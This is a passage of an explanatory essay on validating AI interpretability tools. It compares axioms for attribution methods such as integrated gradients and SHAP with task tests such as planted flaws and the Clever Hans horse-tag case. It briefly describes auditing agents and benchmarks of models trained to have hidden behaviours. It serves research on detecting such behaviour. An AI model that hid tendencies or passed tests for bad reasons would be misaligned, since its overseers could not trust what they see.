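# Formal requirements and practical tests as ways to validate AI alignment tools

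## What is being validated, and what are the two ways of doing it?

Interpretability is the study of what a trained AI model computes and why it behaves as it does. Developers design the training procedure that sets the millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network, but nobody writes the resulting algorithm, and it is mostly unknown. Researchers have therefore built tools that examine a trained model to find, for example, which part of an image drove a decision or whether the model has a hidden tendency that its developers would want to remove. Hidden tendencies are the main worry in AI safety because a model can pass every test its developers thought of for bad reasons.

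An alignment tool's reports can be wrong, so validating the tool means gathering reasons to believe them. Researchers do this in two ways. Some state a property that every acceptable tool of its kind must have, and show that the tool has it. Others give the tool to someone doing a task, such as finding a flaw in a model, and measure whether the person does the task better with it.

### The tools

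An attribution method takes one input to a model and gives each input feature (each pixel of an image, each word of a text) a number for its contribution to the output. For an image, these numbers form a heat map. Methods define contribution differently. Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed very slightly. SHAP, also popular, treats the pixels as players in a cooperative game and divides the winnings among them. These are mathematical properties of the model, and nobody disputes the mathematics. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that the doubtful step is going from such a property to a phrase like "important to the decision".

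Heat maps don't show how a model turns input into output, and circuits are an attempt to describe this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats a model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the flow of information between them. A circuit is the part of the graph thought to carry out one behaviour. A well-studied example comes from small language models, which predict the next token (roughly, the next word). After the sequence A B C A B, the model should predict C. One component copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C also holds information about B. When the model reaches the second B, a later component uses that information to find C and raise its score. Researchers test such a claim by ablation, which means replacing some internal signals with zeros, averages or signals from another input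 and seeing what changes.

Single neurons are awkward parts for a circuit because many of them respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to approximate a model's activations, the list of numbers *h* at some point inside it, as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary: *h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …, with almost every coefficient at zero for any one input. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one recognisable thing and that the model really computes with it. Barez and colleagues warn that an SAE can reproduce the activations well while computing them differently from the model.

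Readers need a written explanation to understand what a direction among thousands of numbers represents. Typically, a language model reads the passages on which a latent is most active and describes what they have in common. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the usual check, which is whether a person or another model can use the description to predict where the latent will be active. A newer kind of explanation comes from a language model trained to answer questions about raw activations. The model's answers are hard to trust even when they are right, because it may reconstruct the original input and infer the rest from that.

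An auditing agent is a language model that investigates another model largely on its own. It sends prompts to the target, reads the replies and decides what to try next. Besides black-box tools, which use only the target's inputs and outputs, some agents can use white-box tools, which read or change its internals. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes auditing frameworks such as Petri, in which an auditor model invents scenarios, simulates tool results and holds long conversations with the target to test a suspicion that a researcher has specified. The agent's report is a plain statement about the target's behaviour, which is easier to mark right or wrong than a heat map if someone knows the answer.

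### No answer key

We can check a classifier's answer about a photograph against a label that a person has given it, but Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020) observe in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* that a "correct" answer is not generally available for explanations.

An example from Zhou and colleagues, used throughout, shows how awkward this is. Developers train a network to detect cancer in X-rays. Some of the images come from a general hospital and some from a specialised cancer centre, which adds a small timestamp to the top-left corner of its images. Cancer is much more common at the centre, so the network can do well by detecting the timestamp. If the developers knew about the timestamp, they would hardly need an interpretability tool, because they could run the network on pairs of images with and without it. They use a heat map because they can't anticipate every such artefact, but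 for the same reason they can't tell whether the heat map has missed one.

Suppose the heat map is bright over the lungs and dark in the corner. Maybe the network does use the lungs. Maybe it uses the corner and the tool missed it. A researcher might check by blanking out the brightest pixels to see whether the prediction falls, and find that it hardly moves. Now the test is under suspicion too. If the network answers "cancer" whenever it detects a tumour or a timestamp, removing either one changes nothing while the other is still there, and the check would wrongly condemn a correct map. (Asking a radiologist whether the map looks sensible doesn't help much either, since a doctor and a network can reach the same diagnosis by different routes.)

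More access to the model doesn't solve the problem. Barez and colleagues describe small networks that had learned group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team worked out the algorithm the networks had learned. A second team argued that this account was incomplete and proposed a different one, then a third team showed that both were incomplete.

### What each approach asks of a heat map

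A formal requirement, also called an axiom or a desideratum in papers, is a property, stated in advance, that every acceptable method of a given kind must have. For the X-ray heat map, one reasonable requirement is that pixels which cannot affect the output get a score of zero. Another is the completeness axiom, which requires the scores to sum to the output on this X-ray minus the output on a reference input, such as an all-black image. If the network outputs 0.9 for the X-ray and 0.1 for the black image, the scores must sum to 0.8.

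Such a property is attractive because a mathematician can prove it once, from the definition of the method, without an answer key. But checking the sum alone gives little information about whether the model relied on the timestamp. A map with 0.7 on the corner and 0.1 on the lungs satisfies the property, and so does a map with those numbers swapped.

A task test measures whether a tool helps someone reach a goal that can be stated without mentioning the tool or interpretability. Finding out whether the network will fail at a hospital that doesn't stamp its images is such a goal, but producing a faithful heat map isn't. The researcher could give one group of developers the network with heat maps and another group the network alone, then count how many in each group work out what is wrong. A fair test would also compare the heat maps with a simple alternative, such as a list of the network's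 worst mistakes. The Alignment Forum post *downstream applications as validation of interpretability* argues for such tests on the grounds that solving a problem nobody else can solve is evidence of a real insight.

### Three kinds of task test

Someone still has to know who found the right answer, and task tests differ mainly in where that knowledge comes from.

Researchers can be most certain of how a model works when they design its workings themselves. Sharkey and colleagues describe methods that compile a short program into a network's weights, so that the network runs exactly that program. In the X-ray case, a researcher would set the weights so that the output depended only on the corner pixels, and any score the tool gave to other pixels would be an error. Such tests are less realistic. *AttributionLab* (2023), which tests attribution methods in fully synthetic settings, concedes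 that these settings may look primitive compared with real data and networks, but defends them as a controlled laboratory for checking methods before deployment.

A planted flaw is a compromise in which the network learns in the ordinary way, but from data that researchers have tampered with. This is hard to do properly because the network may not learn the flaw. If researchers stamp a watermark on every cancer image, the network may still learn from the tumours instead. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds, where the background matched the label perfectly. A model trained on those images did well on the background alone, but it also did well on the animal alone, so a correct map would not necessarily show the background.

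Their remedy is to spoil the old evidence. They keep each image's label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise, and only then add the watermark, according to the new label. Without the watermark, no classifier can now expect an accuracy above max(*r*, 1 − *r*). At *r* = 0.5 the labels are coin tosses and the ceiling is 50%. A network that gets 95 of 100 test images right must be using the watermark, since the odds of doing so by guesswork are below one in 10²². (It may also be using the watermark's absence, so on an unmarked image the correct region is the place where the mark would have been.)

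Zhou and colleagues can then state what a correct map must look like. They add up the absolute scores inside the watermarked region and divide by the total over the image; the result should be close to 1. If they add something uninformative, such as a white border on randomly chosen images, its share of the total should fall towards zero as the network gets better. These formal requirements are checked by experiment on a planted flaw, so the two approaches overlap more in practice than their definitions suggest. Researchers could also give the same doctored network to developers as a task test.

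Researchers now plant flaws in language models too. *AuditBench* (2026) uses 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, and rates each tool by how well an auditing agent performs with it. Some tools that performed well by themselves did not improve the agent's performance.

The remaining cases are real problems that nobody planted. The best-known example is also a watermark. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined an image classifier that recognised horses with excellent accuracy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of about ten thousand photographs. The study used layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method whose scores sum to the model's output. On some horse pictures the heat map was brightest in the lower left corner, over a source tag that appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures.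 The benchmark's organisers and participants had overlooked the tags for years, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Lapuschkin and colleagues then confirmed without the heat map that the classifier was using the tag. Cutting out the tag weakened the classifier's "horse" output, and pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes another such case, a standard classifier that recognises cartons partly by Chinese characters watermarked on the training images.

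The cutting and pasting shows what the classifier does, but it is weaker evidence about the heat map, as Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions: with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, with a watermark on half of each, and with no watermarks. Networks trained under the first condition learned to rely on the watermark. Their AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where the watermark no longer predicted the animal. But all five attribution methods, including the one behind the horse discovery, highlighted the watermark in every condition, even for networks trained without watermarks. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. Whether the test image had a watermark explained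 more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the maps gave that region, while the watermark's role in training explained at most 3%.

So the heat map might have highlighted the horse tag whether or not the classifier used it. A result from 2019 suggests otherwise. For a second classifier, a deep network, the heat map highlighted the horse and rider instead, and removing the tag left the network's output virtually unchanged. A method that merely traced edges should have highlighted the tag both times. But the two classifiers were of very different types, so this is suggestive at best.

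Testing a tool on real problems also does not show how much it missed. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand and overlooked that their deep network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the image borders. They noticed it only when they clustered the heat maps automatically. Auditing agents face the same difficulty. *ANCHOR* notes that they were used to test Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4 before its release, but nobody had a list of the faults they should have found.

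### Where the distinction comes from

The contrast between formal proxies and use by people goes back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which sorts evaluations into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task, for example by measuring whether radiologists make better diagnoses with the explanation. Human-grounded evaluation tests people on a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation and an input. Functionally-grounded evaluation needs no people and takes a formal definition of interpretability, such as how few variables a model uses, as a proxy for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such proxies most appropriate once experiments with people had validated them, and their general rule was that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation".

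Later work changed the terms slightly. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanations for language-processing models, uses functionally-grounded evaluation to mean checking how accurately an explanation reflects the model, which is separate from whether the explanation is short or simple. Auditing agents fit the scheme even less well, because an agent that searches for a planted behaviour pursues a practical goal with no person involved. Having a practical goal is therefore a better sign of a task test than involving people.

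### Four words with several meanings

The literatures on these tools grew up partly apart, and they use some of the same words for different things.

| Word | Meanings in the papers | Use from here on |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The input against which a method measures attributions; a simple rival to a tool; for Davis and colleagues, performance without the explanation; for Clark and colleagues, training without watermarks | "Reference input" for the input (or distribution of inputs), "comparison method" for the rival |
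| Completeness | Attributions sum to a difference in outputs; a circuit leaves out nothing that matters; for Barez and colleagues, the share of a behaviour that the identified components account for | "Completeness axiom" for the sum, "circuit completeness" for the circuit |
| Sensitivity | How far the output moves when an input changes slightly; an axiom that gives a nonzero score to an input feature whose change alone alters the output; how far a result depends on a tool's settings | The plain word for movement of the output, "sensitivity axiom" for the axiom |
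| Feature | A pixel or word; a structure in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept; an entry in an SAE's dictionary | Input features, and the true directions in synthetic data; an SAE's entry is a "latent" |

"Faithfulness" is more ambiguous than any of these. People agree that it means how well an explanation matches what the model computes, but they measure it in many ways. Sharkey and colleagues report that, for circuits, the score depends on how researchers carry out the ablation. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the report also names the measure used.

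## Why state requirements before running tests?

Researchers turned to axioms partly because they could not interpret the results of their own tests. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) considered the tests then in use for heat maps and concluded that a bad result could always mean that the test had altered the image in a misleading way, that the model was misbehaving, or that the attribution method was at fault.

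One such test is like the blanking-out check on the X-ray, but it randomly varies the brightness of the highest-scoring pixels. A large fall in the model's output counts in the method's favour. But the altered picture may be unlike anything in the network's training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. Another test uses boxes that people have drawn around the object in each picture, and measures how much of the attribution lies inside the box. Sundararajan and colleagues' own heat map for a photograph of a butterfly on a leaf partly highlighted the leaf. This is a mistake by the box test, but the network may actually use leaves to recognise butterflies, in which case the map is right and any fault is in the network.

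Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) first wrote down what every attribution method must do, and then looked for a method that provably does it. In their view, this rules out errors that come from the method. That seems too strong, because a proof rules out only the errors that somebody has written an axiom against. Their argument is also a little weaker now, because they had no test that could separate the method's errors from the network's. In a later benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, the network has to rely on a watermark, so if an attribution map misses the watermark, the error comes from the method.

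They did have some practical evidence. When they applied their method to a network that predicts the chemical activity of molecules, they noticed that atoms with different neighbours were getting identical scores. They traced this to the network's architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about bonds and so could not tell such atoms apart. Finding this real fault amounts to a small task test, though without a comparison method.

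### The axioms

Let *F* be the model's output as a function of its input, *x* the input to explain, *x*′ the reference input and *A*ᵢ the attribution to input feature *i*. Sundararajan and colleagues use six axioms, counting the two parts of sensitivity separately.

| Axiom | Formal statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If *x* and *x*′ differ only in feature *i*, and *F*(*x*) ≠ *F*(*x*′), then *A*ᵢ ≠ 0 | Nothing else can have changed the output |
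| Sensitivity (b), also called dummy | If *F* does not depend on feature *i*, then *A*ᵢ = 0 | An input feature that never matters deserves no credit |
| Implementation invariance | If *F* and *G* give the same output for every input, their attributions are the same | Credit for an output should not depend on unimportant details of the network |
| Completeness | The *A*ᵢ sum to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′) | The scores account for the whole change, which gives their size and sign a meaning |
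| Linearity | The attributions for *aF* + *bG* are *a* times those for *F* plus *b* times those for *G* | If a model is a weighted average of two others, so is its explanation |
| Symmetry | If swapping features *i* and *j* never changes *F*, and *x*ᵢ = *x*ⱼ and *x*′ᵢ = *x*′ⱼ, then *A*ᵢ = *A*ⱼ | Features with the same role and the same values deserve the same credit |

The plain gradient fails even Sensitivity (a), which looks too weak to exclude anything. Consider a network with one input and the output *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU(*z*) is *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Between a reference of 0 and an input of 2, the output changes by 1, and only *x* can be responsible. But the curve is flat at 2, so the gradient there is 0 and *x* gets no credit. The same thing could happen with the X-ray network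 from the previous section. Once a timestamp has raised the predicted probability of cancer to its maximum, fading the timestamp very slightly doesn't change the prediction, so a gradient map would be dark in the timestamp's corner.

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation avoid this problem by passing finite changes back through the network, layer by layer, in place of gradients. But they violate implementation invariance. Take these two networks:

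*f* = ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁) − 1 − ReLU(*x*₂))

*g* = ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁ − 1) − ReLU(*x*₂))

*f* and *g* look different but have the same output for every input. Both outputs rise from 0 to 1 between the reference (0, 0) and the input (3, 1). For *f*, DeepLIFT attributes 1.5 of this increase to the first feature and −0.5 to the second. For *g*, it attributes 2 and −1.

How much this matters depends on what the user wants to know. If training could equally well have produced either network, a user who wants to know how the inputs affect the output has no reason to want two answers. But a researcher looking for a circuit does want a tool that distinguishes *f* from *g*, because a circuit describes the difference between them. A method can also fail this axiom and still lead people to a real flaw, as layer-wise relevance propagation did when Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to find the horse tag.

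### Integrated gradients

Gradients satisfy implementation invariance but not sensitivity (a), and DeepLIFT does the reverse. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a method that has both properties, integrated gradients. It moves in a straight line from the reference input to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average for each input feature by how far that feature has moved:

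IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ (*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) dα

In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. Multiplying the average gradient, 1/2, by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output.

This is the completeness axiom at work, and it holds in general. Let *G*(α) be the model's output a fraction α of the way along the line. By the chain rule,

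*G*′(α) = Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ,

where the gradients are those at that point of the line. Integrating the right-hand side from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the sum of the integrated gradients. Integrating the left-hand side gives *G*(1) − *G*(0), by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and this is *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′).

The original paper assumed only that the function is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere, but the proof needs slightly more. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) gives the counterexample of Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. The paper proves the result for functions whose output cannot change faster than some fixed multiple of the change in input, provided that the gradient exists at almost every point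 of the line. Common networks meet the first condition but can violate the second. For example, max(*x*₁, *x*₂) has no gradient where the two inputs are equal, which is the case at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so integrated gradients are undefined along that line.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line. Developers can use completeness to check the approximation by adding up the scores, and take more points if the total is off by more than about 5%.

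Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that completeness implies sensitivity (a). This is true for integrated gradients, because the factor (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) gives every unchanged feature zero credit, so the one changed feature must get all of it. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, note that it isn't true for attribution methods in general, since a method could satisfy completeness by giving all the credit to an unchanged feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, still present the implication as general.

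### Shapley values and SHAP

A second family of methods comes from the theory of cooperative games. Several players earn a sum of money together, and the problem is how to divide it. A function *v* gives the earnings *v*(*S*) of every possible group *S*, with *v* = 0 for the empty group. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed to let the players join one at a time, record how much each adds on joining, and average this over all possible orders. With *n* players, player *i* receives

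φᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over all groups *S* without *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with all four of these properties. The payments sum to *v* of the full group (efficiency). Two players who add the same amount to every group containing neither of them get the same payment (symmetry). A player who never adds anything gets nothing (dummy). The payments for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the payments for each game (linearity).

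The proof starts with simple games that have value 1 if everyone in a particular team has joined and 0 otherwise. By the dummy axiom, players outside the team get nothing. By symmetry and efficiency, the team's members share the 1 equally. Every other game is a weighted sum of these team games, so linearity determines each player's share in it.

When input features are the players, *v*(*S*) is the model's output with only the features in *S* present. (Data Shapley treats training examples as the players.) *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) calls the feature-based method SHAP and gives it three axioms. Local accuracy is the same as the completeness axiom. Missingness requires an attribution of zero for features that are absent from the input. Consistency requires that if a feature adds at least as much to every group in a second model as in the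 first, its attribution must not be lower in the second. The paper presents SHAP as the only method in its class with all three properties, and notes that six existing methods belong to that class.

But a network can't normally run with half its inputs missing, so someone has to decide what "missing" means. Suppose the X-ray network outputs 1 if an image has a timestamp and 0 otherwise. Half of all the images come from the cancer centre, and exactly those images have both the timestamp and a faint grain left by the centre's scanner, which the network ignores. For an image with the timestamp, the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the difference of 1/2 has to be divided between the timestamp and the grain.

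Lundberg and Lee define *v*(*S*) as the average output over images that share the known features. Under this definition, knowing about the grain is as informative as knowing about the stamp, so each gets 1/4. If we instead fill in missing features from randomly chosen images, regardless of the known features, the stamp gets 1/2 and the grain gets 0. Several of Lundberg and Lee's own approximations effectively make this second choice, because they assume that features are independent.

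Both answers satisfy all of Shapley's axioms, but the first gives credit to the grain, which the network ignores. The axioms allow this because the grain is not a dummy in that game. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) responds to such problems by proposing axioms about the model instead of the game.

### Two good methods that disagree

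Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when they share a reference input and a way of removing features. For example, suppose a model outputs min(*x*₁, *x*₂), the smaller of its two features, the reference input is (0, 0), and the input being explained is (1, 3).

On the straight line from the baseline to the input, *x*₂ is always three times *x*₁. The smaller number is therefore always *x*₁, so the output equals *x*₁ and its gradient is 1 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂. Integrated gradients give (1, 0). For the Shapley values, we switch on the inputs one at a time. The output stays at 0 until the second input is switched on, so that input gets all the credit. Averaging over the two possible orders gives (1/2, 1/2).

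Both methods satisfy every axiom in the table above. The symmetry axiom does not decide between them because it applies only to features with equal values, and the values here are 1 and 3. Shapley's symmetry axiom, a different requirement with the same name, does require an equal split, since neither input adds anything without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

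How a developer reads an attribution map may matter a good deal when they are looking for a flaw. Suppose *x*₁ is the strength of a tumour-like shape in an X-ray, *x*₂ is the strength of the timestamp, and the network's cancer score is the smaller of the two. If the shape is weaker, integrated gradients give it all the credit and the timestamp none, even though the score would be 0 without the timestamp. A developer who takes the map as a list of what the network needs will miss its dependence on the timestamp, but they will not be misled if they take it as a list of what limited the score.

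Other examples favour integrated gradients. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) consider a function that amounts to *x*₁¹⁰⁰ × *x*₂, with the reference (0, 0) and the input (2, 2). Shapley values split the output equally between the two variables, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find naive. Integrated gradients give *x*₁ a share of 100/101, because it accounts for 100 of the 101 factors in the product.

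### Was either method the only possible one?

Both 2017 papers used uniqueness theorems to argue for their methods. If only one method has all the properties we want, we don't need to compare it with the others. These theorems were wrong as stated.

Integrated gradients uses a straight line from the reference to the input, but each route between them gives a different "path method". Sundararajan and colleagues argued for integrated gradients in two steps. They first claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance, though their remark about Shapley values shows that they also knew of averages over several routes. They then claimed that the straight line is the only route that preserves symmetry.

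They based the first claim on a theorem from economics about sharing a project's cost among the people who place demands on it. Lundstrom and colleagues found that the theorem does not carry over to neural networks. In the economic problem, extra demand never lowers the cost, and nobody's share is negative. Increasing an input to a network can lower its output, so attributions have to be allowed to be negative, and this allows methods that the theorem had excluded.

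For example, suppose the output is *x*₁*x*₂, the reference is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). The route goes once around the unit square before it reaches its end: (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1). Adding up the changes in output as each feature moves gives −1 for *x*₁ and 2 for *x*₂. These scores sum to 1, as completeness requires, and the method satisfies the other three axioms too. But it is absurd to give *x*₁ a negative score when increasing it never lowers the output. No average over direct routes, on which each feature only moves towards its final value, could give this result.

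Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the theorem by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if moving features from the reference towards the input never lowers the output. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are exactly the averages over direct routes from the reference to the input. These methods include integrated gradients, which uses one route, and Shapley values, which average over *n*! routes that change one feature at a time.

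The second claim failed because the symmetry axiom applies only in special cases. Lerma and Lucas constructed routes that satisfy the axiom because they are straight when two features start equal and end equal, and curve only in other cases. They admit that the construction is artificial and see no reason to use it in practice. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn excluded such routes with another axiom, which requires attributions to stay the same when an input's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Among methods that use a single direct route, only integrated gradients satisfies both axioms.

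Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also proved uniqueness in other ways. In one version, they require each input's credit to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the reference is zero. They concede that this requirement, which makes sense for investors who pay into a common fund, looks less natural for machine learning. They think there is unlikely to be a single best attribution method.

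The theorem about SHAP also had a gap. Lundberg and Lee claimed that symmetry is redundant because consistency implies it. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample. Suppose we switch on the features in the same fixed order every time and credit each with the change it makes. The scores sum correctly, absent features get nothing, and a feature that adds more to every group gets more. But when an output needs two features together, whichever comes last gets all the credit, which violates symmetry. Van Batenburg proves that SHAP is unique once symmetry is restored as a fourth property.

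These corrections weaken the argument that a user has no alternative, though they don't change the number that either method gives for any input. They also show one advantage of stating requirements formally, because Lundstrom and colleagues could identify the exact assumption that failed and add the one that was missing. This is rarely possible when two benchmarks disagree.

### What axioms do well

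One counterexample is enough to exclude a whole class of methods. Sundararajan and colleagues used small networks to show that gradients, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation can all give a zero to the only input that changed. Tests on photographs, however many, would not have shown this as clearly, because someone could always have blamed the photographs. A proof needs no test set, and it also holds for models that don't exist yet, as long as they meet its assumptions.

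Writing the axioms down also forces people to notice choices that a heat map doesn't show, most importantly the choice of reference input. Sarpong and Commey give a simple example with the output *x*₁*x*₂ and the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients give attributions of (1/2, 1/2) from the reference (0, 0), but (0, 1) from the reference (1, 0), since only *x*₂ has changed. The model, input and method are the same in both cases, and each answer is correct for its reference.

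For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black picture as the baseline because it contains no objects and the model's output for it is usually near zero. But the factor (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) is then zero for every black pixel in the input, however much the model relies on that pixel. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that has to recognise a blackbird. Similarly, if a hospital marked its X-rays with a black square, the square would be dark on the map even if the network used nothing else.

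One remedy is to average the results for a black and a white reference. Another is to use many training images as references, so that the attributions sum to the output minus the average output over the references. A near-zero output is not enough to make an image a good reference. Someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" was zero, but if that picture were the reference, traces of the microscope would appear in the explanation of an elephant.

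According to Gevaert and Saeys, a large family of attribution methods involves three choices: which behaviour of the model to explain, how to remove features, and how to combine the results into scores. An axiom such as efficiency constrains only the third choice. Methods can therefore contradict each other even when they satisfy the same axioms, which supposedly single out one method.

### How researchers justify axioms now

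In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues regarded a method's failure to satisfy an axiom as a fundamental weakness. Recent authors tend to be less strict. Sarpong and Commey think there is usually no answer to which of two explanations is correct, and that the useful question is which axioms the user prefers. They value axioms because theorems hold across datasets, and because axioms let researchers trace disagreements to their source and see when apparently different methods are the same. They propose that researchers report a ten-item checklist of assumptions along with a heat map.

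*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) takes a similar view of reliability. It checks common methods against four axioms about stability, for instance under small changes to the input or redundant input features. Its stated aim is to characterise the methods, not rank them. Many of the results are conditional. For example, integrated gradients are stable under small changes to the input if the model's gradients are well behaved, but can fail the redundancy axiom when features are correlated.

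Axioms can also show that people want several different things. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, study explanations of how a decision could have been different, such as "with an income of $35,000 you would have got the loan". They state nine axioms and prove that certain combinations are impossible. For example, no method can always give a non-empty explanation while citing only facts shared by every case with the same decision, because some decisions have no such shared fact. They identify five types of explanation rather than a single best one, three of which they consider new. They justify the approach on the grounds that it is clear and allows systematic comparison.

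Some researchers now include practical limits in their axioms. Exact Shapley values for 20 input features require the model's average output for 2²⁰ (about a million) groups of features. *ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule that needs at most 2*n* + 2 groups, or 42 in this case. The paper proves that, for four or more features, this is the only rule that satisfies five axioms, one of which limits how many groups a method may use. The rule can give a zero to a feature that matters in some groups, which the paper defends as a concession to limits on computation, without claiming that it is fair. The paper then tests how closely the rule agrees with exact SHAP on house prices and other tabular data. The agreement is close, but a user learns little from this without a separate reason to trust SHAP.

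The most direct dissent comes from Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, who argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove that for a smooth model, any method satisfying completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b), plus a continuity condition, gives the gradient times the change in the input, plus a remainder. The more nearly linear the model, the smaller the remainder must be. They suspect that such methods therefore inherit the known faults of gradient maps, including a tendency to trace edges. They keep only linearity, decide what the right attribution is for very simple models, and build up to complicated ones by addition. (This moves the difficulty to the simple models, where different choices again lead to different methods.)

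But their limit on the remainder grows with the number of input features and the model's curvature, and it could be too loose to be useful for an image classifier. The network 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) has a sharp bend. Even if we round it off slightly, the gradient at *x* = 2 is still almost 0 while integrated gradients give almost 1, so the remainder is almost the whole attribution.

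## What must an explanation of phrases and other groups satisfy?

So far, each explanation score has applied to a single input feature, but models often respond to combinations of features. Suppose a classifier of film reviews, where a positive output means praise, gives 0 for a blank text, 2 for "interesting", −1 for "not" and −3 for "not interesting". How much did the word "interesting" contribute to the −3?

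Occlusion blanks out a word and subtracts the new score from the old one. Blanking out "interesting" in "not interesting" changes the score from −3 to −1, so occlusion gives the word −2. Its Shapley value is 0, the average of its effect when it is added first (2) and when it is added second (−2). Both answers are correct by their own definitions, but a reader couldn't tell from either one that the classifier treats "interesting" as praise and that "not" reverses it.

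A hierarchical explanation scores the words, then the phrases they form, then the whole sentence. Here it would show 2 and −1 for the words and −3 for the phrase, so the reader can see where praise turns into criticism. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) uses the same phrase, though not these numbers, to argue that such explanations need requirements of their own.

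### Building the hierarchy

A sentence of 20 words contains 190 phrases of two or more neighbouring words, which is too many to show anyone. *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) proposed agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) to choose among them. ACD scores each word, takes the highest-scoring ones, and tries adding a neighbouring word to each. It ranks these extensions by how much the extra word adds to the score, keeps those near the top, and repeats until it has covered the sentence. For "not very good", it first joins "very" and "good" into a strongly positive phrase, which "not" then makes negative.

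In one of their examples, a network wrongly classified a negative review as positive. It correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a later phrase, about failing to lift the film out of the ordinary, as negative. The mistake arose only when the network combined the two phrases, so a list of word scores could not have shown where it happened.

### The two requirements

Write φ(*p*, *x*) for the score of phrase *p* in sentence *x*. Jin and colleagues' first requirement is non-additivity, which means that a phrase's score is not the sum of its words' scores:

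φ(*p*, *x*) ≠ Σ φ(*x*ᵢ, *x*), summed over the words *x*ᵢ in *p*.

Taken literally, this requirement is too strong, because if a classifier simply adds up its words, a phrase's score should equal the sum of its words' scores. A more sensible reading is that the method must allow the phrase's score to differ from that sum when words interact. This requirement is still weak, because a method could satisfy it by adding a random number to every phrase's score.

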